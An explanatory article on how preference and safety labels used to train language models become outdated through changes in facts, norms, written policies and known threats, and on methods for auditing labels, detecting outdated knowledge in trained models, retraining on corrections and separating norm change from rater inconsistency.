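# How preference and safety labels used to train AI go out of date, and how to repair them

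## What a preference or safety label is, and how it goes out of date

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including many that nobody would want from an assistant, so developers train it further on recorded judgements. A preference label records that somebody judged one response to a prompt better than another. A safety label records a judgement about whether a safety rule allows a prompt or response. Developers may train on a label long after the judgement was made, and more than once. If the right judgement has changed since then, the model learns the old one.

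### From a judgement to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest public accounts of how preference labels are made. It describes the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, then asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The higher-ranked response in each pair is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. The rankings used for training covered about 33,000 prompts.

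Raters follow a written set of rules, called a policy. The InstructGPT instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and explained which should take priority when they conflict. OpenAI now publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, and some of its examples are written as preference pairs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces one in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The response that complies with the rules provides the plan, while the one that violates them first asks the user to defend the ethics of the business.

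The rater can be an AI model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has Claude produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, from a written policy that the company calls a constitution. An AI judge works faster than human contractors, but it has a knowledge cutoff, the latest date represented in its training data, so a label it produces today can reflect a judgement that is two years old. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, warn that such judges adapt poorly to new or evolving situations for similar reasons.

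Developers commonly use the pairs to train a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training from human feedback, traces the standard method to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns comparisons into scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward model gives these responses the scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number $z$ into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as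 possible. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They showed that the score of a response can be written in terms of how much more probable the trained language model makes it than a frozen copy, the reference model, does. What remains is a term that depends only on the prompt, and this cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the language model on the pairs themselves, by minimising this loss:

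$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \text{where } s = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The sum runs over all $N$ preference pairs in the dataset. The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ now come from the expression on the right, where $y$ is the chosen response for $s_w$ and the rejected response for $s_l$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to the reference model. The other symbols are defined above.

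Neither formula contains a date, so a pair from 2021 counts as much as a pair from last week. Suppose a dataset holds 400 labels for the same two responses, A and B. The 300 older labels favour A, the 100 recent ones favour B, and everyone has since come to prefer B. The Bradley-Terry fit for this pair alone minimises $-300\log p - 100\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. The minimum is at $p = 0.75$, so the reward model still scores A higher. Its scores would be the same if 400 raters had split three to one on a single afternoon. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that these methods assume preferences don't change, so real change looks like noise in the labels. The paper then adds a time variable to the formula.

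DPO also gives a pair more weight in each training step the more the model's implied scores conflict with the pair's label. Once recent pairs have moved the model towards B, the old pairs that favour A conflict with its scores, so they push the model back towards A more strongly.

Many safety labels are used to train a guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts or responses against safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy, and a classifier learns to tell the two apart. The classifier is trained without the policy's wording or date, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

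### What counts as outdated

A label is outdated if it was right when the rater gave it but would be different if given today. If $X$ is what the rater sees (the prompt and the responses) and $Y$ is the label, then $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label for the same material, has changed between the two dates. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift. The more specific term for preference labels is preference drift.

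Label noise differs from drift because a noisy label was wrong or arbitrary from the start. Yeh and colleagues found a clear case in a public Anthropic dataset. A user who had just agreed that board games were a good idea for a date asked for other suggestions. The chosen response kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together. Noise is also common enough to hide drift. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

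Users may also start to send different prompts. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls a change in $P(X)$ covariate drift, and "pure" covariate drift if $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. If thousands of people start asking about a new tax, a dataset from before the tax needs additional labels, but its existing labels may all still be right. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lists a third possibility, label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change but the material under each label looks the same. This can happen when unsafe prompts become more frequent, for instance. According to the same paper, concept drift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(Y \mid X)$ is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

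The word "staleness" is more confusing, because a large technical literature uses it for something else. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines generate responses while others keep updating the model, so a response may come from a version several updates behind the one that learns from it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures staleness as that lag, counted in model versions. In its experiments with training on mathematics problems, larger lags slowed early learning, even though the correct answers had not changed. A response from the newest version has no staleness in this sense. A reward model trained on outdated labels will still score that response by the old standard, so methods for controlling staleness do not fix outdated labels.

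### Four causes

Labels go out of date because facts change, norms change, somebody revises the written policy, or a threat becomes known. This table gives one made-up pair for each cause. In every row, both responses keep the same wording but the verdict flips.

| Cause | Prompt | Chosen then, rejected today | Rejected then, chosen today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact changes | How many countries belong to NATO? | "30." | "32." |
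| A norm changes | Write a line announcing the annual report from the head of our board. | "The chairman will present his report." | "The chair will present their report." |
| The written policy changes | Write a letter persuading my father to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. | A persuasive letter, as requested | A reply that declines to persuade him and suggests a talk with his doctor |
| A threat becomes known | My daughter rang and asked for money. I know her voice. Is that proof enough? | "Yes, if you know her voice well." | "No. Hang up and call her on her usual number." |

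The NATO pair is the easiest to deal with because changes of this sort have dates that anyone can look up. A rater in 2022 was right to reject "32", but it became the correct answer after Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Yeh and colleagues name politics, law and technology as the usual subjects of questions whose answers depend on when they are asked.

Changes in norms rarely have a clear date. A rater who once marked down "their" for a single person was applying the grammar of the time, and some people would still do so. Yeh and colleagues give ideas of inclusivity as an example and say that cultural change, new laws and new ethical insight can shift them. Son and colleagues add that the group of people answering may itself change, so the majority verdict can flip even if no individual has changed their mind.

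The label on the blood pressure letter can change even if the facts and the raters' values stay the same, because it also depends on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The persuasive letter wins under the first instruction and most likely loses under the second. They also report that the instructions kept changing as they worked out what they wanted to measure. Anthropic, too, replaced its earlier list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026, and describes the new text as a living document. *SingGuard* (2026) is a guardrail that receives its rules along with the content. To train it, its developers edit a rule and recompute the label of the same example. An added exemption can change the label from "unsafe" to "safe",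 and a wider prohibition can do the opposite. A safety label is therefore incomplete without a record of the rule behind it.

Unlike the NATO question, the phone call prompt never mentions what changed. Before software could easily imitate voices, a familiar voice was decent evidence of who was calling, and a rater could find advice to hang up overcautious. A search for outdated facts would probably miss this pair, since neither response states a checkable fact. New knowledge about threats can also loosen rules. OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter written policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use, so a label from the first weeks after a launch may turn out too strict.

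These causes overlap, since a newly discovered threat often leads to a revised written policy some months later. Until the policy is revised, a label can be correct under the current rule but already be bad advice.

### Correcting the label does not correct the model

If somebody now swaps the two NATO responses in the dataset, the file will be right, but the reward model trained on the old file will still score "30" above "32", and the language model trained against that reward model will keep whatever tendency it picked up. Training uses labels to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and later changes to the file don't change the weights. Traditional guardrails have the same problem, and OpenAI notes that changing the written policy means retraining the classifier.

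An old label can also affect much more than its own prompt. A reward model scores responses that no rater has seen, so an outdated verdict on one letter about tablets will influence its scores for other letters. If a language model trained with that reward model then serves as an AI judge, it may repeat the old verdict in new labels that carry a recent date.

Even when a developer keeps its rules current, its models' behaviour lags behind them. OpenAI aims to keep the Model Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' behaviour and says that training may lag behind updates to the text. Changes to the rules also complicate measurement. When OpenAI tested successive models for compliance with the Model Spec, it attributed a small part of the apparent improvement to judging older models by newer rules. When it tested its gpt-oss-safeguard guardrails on examples labelled for a 2022 paper,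 it had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since then.

Old labels stay in use partly because new ones are expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, and Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, treats adaptation to drifting preferences and safety constraints as a separate training stage called continual alignment. The people who maintain the data first find the labels that have gone out of date, then repair both the dataset and the models trained on it, and finally test whether the update changed the intended behaviour and nothing else.

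## Finding outdated facts in labels and in trained models

A thorough check for outdated facts covers both the labels and any model already trained on them, and the two need different tests.

### Auditing the labels

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) audited five public question sets that developers use to test whether language models get facts right. The oldest, TriviaQA, came out in 2017 and the newest, SelfAware, in 2023. One stored answer in SelfAware lists China as the country with the most people, but India has since overtaken it.

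The audit begins by picking out the questions whose answers can change. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, whether each question had a checkable factual answer and whether that answer could change over time. They ran the model three times per question and took the majority answer. On 150 questions that people had also judged, this filter caught every time-sensitive one, though judging by the published scores, about one in six of the questions it flagged were not time-sensitive. These false alarms are less serious than misses, because they only lead to an unnecessary search, while a missed question never gets checked.

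The next step was to find today's answer to each question. The software searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted an answer from the results. Wikipedia was enough for only 22% of the questions. For each of the others, the software split the question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google, and had Qwen2.5-14B judge after each round whether there was enough evidence, up to a limit of 15 searches. The software ran all the searches on 18 and 19 July 2025, so "today" means the same thing for every question.

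Finally, a language model checks whether today's answer and the stored one state the same fact, ignoring differences in wording or date format. Human reviewers judged 97% of its results correct.

Jiang and colleagues summarise the results with three metrics. For each of the $n$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the stored answer, $y_i^*$ today's answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the answer from the model being tested. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

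$$\text{Dataset drift score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation misleading rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

$$\text{Temporal alignment gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose stored answer is outdated. It depends only on the dataset, while the other two measures also depend on the model being tested. The misleading rate is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model gives today's answer and is marked wrong for it. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against today's answers minus its accuracy against the stored ones, so a positive gap means the model is more current than the dataset.

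| Dataset | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 11–22% |

The published drift scores run from 24% to 64%, but about a third is a better summary because both ends of that range look like errors. They match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against today's answers on the same two datasets to two decimal places, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. The paper's other results also rule them out. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave today's answer to 77.8% of the questions, including 17.1% of all questions where that answer differed from the stored one. For the remaining 60.7%, the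 stored answer is still current, so at most 39% can be outdated, which rules out the 64% score. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched only today's answer in 24.1% of cases and only the stored answer in 11.0%, so at least 35% of stored answers must be outdated, which rules out the 24% score. The other three scores, from 28% to 37%, roughly fit the rest of the paper.

Even when a third of the time-sensitive questions have outdated answers, those questions can be a small part of the whole dataset. They make up less than 1% of all questions in TriviaQA and about 7% in TruthfulQA.

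Outdated labels mostly lower the scores of models that are up to date. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 37% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, and about two thirds of those correct answers were marked wrong. Since only a tenth of the questions are time-sensitive, this lowers its score on the whole test by about 2.5 points, which could be enough to rank it below a less current model.

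Old text in a prompt can also lead a model to give an outdated answer. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and Jiang and colleagues tested the models with and without it. Adding the passage moved GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap from +4.4 points to −14.9, and seven of the eight models moved in the same direction. Part of this shift is expected, since BoolQ's makers meant it as a reading test and the stored answer is the one the passage supports. But *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports the same effect for retrieved documents, which can overturn an answer that a model gets right without them. An auditor should therefore check whether a prompt contains source text before marking its label as outdated, because an answer from 2019 is still right if the user asked what a 2019 article says.

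### From test questions to preference pairs

All five datasets are test sets, so they are only indirect evidence about preference data. People write test questions to have short, checkable answers, whereas many preference prompts ask for a poem, some code or personal advice. The share of time-sensitive labels in preference data could therefore be quite different.

The auditor also has to check both responses in a preference pair against today's facts. If the chosen response is now wrong and the rejected one is now right, the auditor can swap them. If both are wrong, as with "30" and "31" for the number of NATO members, the pair needs a new response. If both are right, the rater must have preferred one for some other reason, and the label can stand.

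In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied a rule like this to a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini marked each response as factual or not, and the software swapped the two whenever only the rejected response was factual. This is the closest evidence from real preference pairs, but it covers all factual errors, including answers that were wrong from the start, such as a confident claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. To deal with outdated facts, the method would need a search step, because a judge that relies on its own training could mark a newly correct answer as an error, and the swap would then favor the outdated answer.

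As a rough guide to scale, suppose that a dataset holds 10,000 preference labels, that 10% of them depend on time-sensitive facts, and that 37% of those are outdated, as Jiang and colleagues reported for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.37 = 370$$

That is 3.7% of the dataset. But the 37% comes from an automatic checker that makes mistakes of its own. When reviewers looked at 105 of the retrieved answers, they found 89.5% accurate. Suppose the true rate is only 30%, so that 300 of the 1,000 time-sensitive labels are outdated and 700 are current. The checker retrieves a wrong answer for 10.5% of the 700, about 74 labels, and reports them as outdated because they don't match. It also reports all 300 of the truly outdated labels, provided that any wrong answer it retrieves for them differs from the stored one too. The reported rate is then:

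$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.105 \approx 0.37$$

The reported rate can thus be 37% when the true rate is 30%, and a fifth of the flagged labels would still be right. Automatically swapping every flagged pair would add about 74 errors to the dataset, so a person should check flagged labels before anyone changes them.

The checker can also miss outdated labels, for instance when it finds an old web page that repeats the stored answer. Jiang and colleagues made this more likely by instructing the model to accept evidence that was not the most recent. If every wrong retrieval for an outdated label led to a miss like this, the same true rate of 30% would be measured as 34%.

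The language model that compares the answers may also make errors. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave AI judges false reference answers and found that the judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. They did so less on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about stable ones, which is mildly reassuring for this kind of audit.

### Testing the trained model

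To find out what a trained model has learned, someone has to ask it questions whose right answers at each date are on record, because an audit of the dataset can't show this. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), since retitled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this with 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left their posts. The facts cover heads of government, sports coaches, the chairs of organisations and the owners of companies. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and the software compares the model's answer with everyone who has held the post.

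This sorts the answers into five main knowledge states. The examples in the table are from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022.

| State | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: "Carney" |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: "Toshiba" (correct: Sharp) |
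| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had already left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: "Tuchel" (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: "Wolf" (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: "Bilić" (correct: Jelavić) |

Obsolete-current answers, in which a model answers as if it were still the day of its cutoff, were the rarest of the three mistakes about changed facts. In the combined published counts for six models, they made up 13% of these mistakes, while stale recall made up 15% and confabulation 72%. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and some of the questions were about minor football clubs, so larger models may well confabulate less.

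A formerly true answer and an invented one need different repairs. The model learned the formerly true answer, "Wolf", from text or labels that were right at the time, and a developer can look for those and replace them. The invented answer, "Bilić", may not come from an outdated label, so correcting the dataset would probably not prevent that kind of mistake. Training the model to look things up or admit ignorance might do more.

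Stale recall is also harder for a developer to spot than confabulation. A common warning sign is high entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over many possible next words instead of strongly favouring one. Average entropy was 1.1 for stable-correct answers, 2.0 for stale recall and 2.9 for confabulations. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of them were more confident than the typical correct answer. Repeating the question doesn't help much either, because the model tends to give the same outdated name.

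Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes while answering and predict whether the fact has changed since the cutoff. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly picked changed fact than to a randomly picked unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes first scored 0.94 or more, but a probe could do well just by detecting "2026" in the question, because only questions about dates after the cutoff can involve facts that have changed since then. When the researchers kept only questions about years after the cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods based on uncertainty or general signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 on the same questions.

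It is less clear what the probes detect. A model trained up to September 2022 has no record of a coach who arrived in 2024, so the signal can't be knowledge of the change. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that it reflects competition between several possible answers during recall. It might also reflect how often that kind of fact changes, since clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. To rule out such explanations, the researchers asked pairs of models with different training cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the cutoffs. The probe on the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate what the models had learned.

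In practice, the dated questions are more useful than the probes because they work on any model that accepts a prompt. A probe requires access to the model's internal activity and examples already known to have changed. Both methods are limited to facts with clear dates, and the researchers exclude changes in norms and scientific consensus.

### What medical guidelines add

Evidence from medicine also counts against the idea of a model stuck in the past. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which successive versions of the same organisation's clinical guidelines differ. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". When asked for the current guideline, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right recommendation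 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the superseded recommendation the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines, whereas it should have risen if their knowledge had simply stopped at an earlier date. The models had often learned both recommendations without learning which belonged to which year. In another test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of 2000, 2001 and so on up to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at about the right year in 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern.

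Outdated advice is still the main risk when people ask for current advice. GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation about five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suspect that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other documents have had less time to cite them. If so, a model can choose old advice over new even when the new guideline came out well before its cutoff.

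The results for law are weaker. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about the law before and after October 2014, and they did only slightly better on the questions about the later period. The difference was statistically significant only when the models could search the web, so it may come from what search engines return.

The medical results imply that an AI judge used to sort old labels needs to see the old guideline as well as the new one. A judge that can't recall what the 2018 guideline recommended can't reliably tell an outdated label from one that was wrong from the start.

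### Locating the real cutoff

Sorting a model's answers into the five states requires a cutoff date, as does deciding which questions an AI judge needs to look up. Developers often publish a cutoff date, but it may not match what the model has learned. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measure the cutoff from a model's answers to questions about news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft questions from them, and kept 1,713 questions, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered before the event. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

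After the scores are sorted by event date, an algorithm searches for points where their average changes abruptly. It divides the timeline into segments so that the scores in each segment lie close to that segment's average. Each extra division adds a fixed penalty, which keeps the algorithm from starting a new segment every time a week's scores are low. The researchers also track refusals, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data covered them.

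| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Drops found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

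Asking the model for its cutoff is the worst method, as all four models gave a date well before their developer's. The developer's date is close to the last measured drop for the first three models, but about ten months too late for gpt-oss-120b. Errors like this can change the results of other tests. Elbadry and colleagues used December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.1-8B, but Pęzik and colleagues place it in March 2023. If the earlier date is right, some of the answers counted as anachronisms concern changes that were not in the model's training data.

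Many models' scores drop twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs correspond to different stages of training. But eleven models from nine companies have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. That would be a strange coincidence if each drop reflected one company's training schedule. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may share a source of web text that has less material from then on. The last drop is therefore better evidence of a cutoff than the first.

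The scoring also has some errors. An AI judge whose training data doesn't include the boxer George Foreman's death may give full marks to a model that says he is still alive in 2025. For one model the researchers checked, 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff received the top score through lucky guesses or judging errors like this one, too few to hide the drop in scores.

### Whether training on corrected facts works

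Once an audit has corrected the labels, the obvious next step is to train the model on them. An early experiment suggested that this could make the model less truthful. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S model could already produce. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at other questions. A simple linear equation described most of the effect:

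$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on separate test questions, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The equation gives an accuracy of 44.2% when the model has learned a dataset of only known facts, and 28.6% when it has learned one of only unknown facts.

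Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the harm by stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data instead of 50, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts. Early stopping therefore limits the harm from new facts that happen to be in the training data, but it is little use for teaching a model new facts.

Later work found a way to do both. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and saw accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fall by about 15 percentage points. The fall did not occur when they trained only on facts the model already knew. They then added a second term to the training loss:

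$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards the model for learning the training answers. The second penalises it for moving its predictions away from those of a frozen copy, saved after one pass over known facts. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the loss on known facts to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

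The cause seems to be interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A developer who updates the number of NATO members should therefore check the model's answers about similar organisations, such as the European Union, as well as a general sample. When an update isn't meant to teach any facts, a simpler option is to train only the attention layers, which move information between words. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the task while picking up almost none of the new facts.

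These two experiments taught models facts they lacked, whereas an outdated fact has to be replaced. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested replacement by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims, some about events before its training cutoff and some about later ones. The researchers fine-tuned it on 40,000 varied synthetic documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For plausible claims, the model usually used the new claim in related tasks and kept asserting it when another model argued against it. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. Directly editing particular weights consistently worked poorly, and when a claim appeared only in the prompt, the model often abandoned it when challenged.

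So fine-tuning can replace a fact thoroughly, but that result took far more than one corrected label. At the same rate, 370 separate facts would need 14.8 million synthetic documents. True corrections may need fewer, since they don't conflict with the rest of what the model has learned. Still, swapping the two responses in a single NATO pair seems unlikely to change what a model says about NATO in other contexts.

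None of these three studies trained on preference pairs, and Gekhman and colleagues explicitly left DPO for later work. The closest evidence is a factuality experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues, in which standard DPO raised the rate of responses with noticeable factual errors in five of seven models, from 18% to 24% in Qwen2-7B. Their modified version swaps the responses in misordered pairs and requires a larger margin in favour of the factual response when the other contains an error. This gave a lower error rate than standard DPO in all seven models, including 8% in Qwen2-7B. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may be agreement with its judgments. The experiment measured general factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how many corrected pairs a model needs to learn one new fact.

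## Telling changed norms from inconsistent raters

If a label depends on a fact, anyone can look up whether the fact has changed. For most other preference and safety labels, the only evidence is another human judgement, and people often contradict their own earlier answers. Suppose a rater marked a joke about a colleague's weight as harmless in 2022 and marks it as harmful today. The rater may have changed their mind. They may still find the joke harmless but be following a new norm, knowing that most people now object to it. Or the joke may be a borderline case that they would label harmless again tomorrow.

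| Explanation | Typical sign | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The rater changed their mind | Steady answers in each period, but different ones in the two periods | Update this rater's labels, and ask other raters before changing the dataset |
| The rater follows a new norm | Many raters move in the same direction on the same items | Relabel all items of that kind |
| The rater is inconsistent | Answers flip as often within a day as over several years | Collect more judgements per item, or ask a clearer question |

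If the developer changed its written policy between two rounds of labeling, the reason the labels differ is already documented. Otherwise, someone has to measure how often raters contradict themselves even when norms haven't changed.

### How often raters contradict themselves

The most detailed evidence comes from choices about kidney transplants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

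Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the features split four against four. The researchers shuffled the patients and features each time to disguise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and they were much more consistent on the easy ones. People who took longer to decide were less consistent, which is evidence against carelessness as the main cause.

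This first measure, response stability, is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison that match their most common answer. Somebody who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. But steady answers to six comparisons could hide a change in how a person decides, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. It estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature. The researchers then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated model stability:

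$$\text{Model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two models that agree 80% of the time when chance would give 50% score 0.6.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. The effect is small, but it is the study's best sign of real change, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally at every interval. The two measures are otherwise hard to separate. They correlate at 0.65, perhaps partly because a model fitted to 60 erratic choices will be erratic too.

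Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which means that about half of them count as unstable by definition:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
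| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed the weights |

AI models trained on the answers did worse for unstable participants. The researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on choices left out of training. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random slip. But when the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, the error rate for people unstable on both measures grew with time in three of four tests. This would be expected if their preferences were changing, though growing fatigue could have the same effect.

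Two weeks is too short for a society's moral views to shift. The study's 20% therefore measures how unstable answers are from one session to the next, not the share of old labels that changed norms have made outdated.

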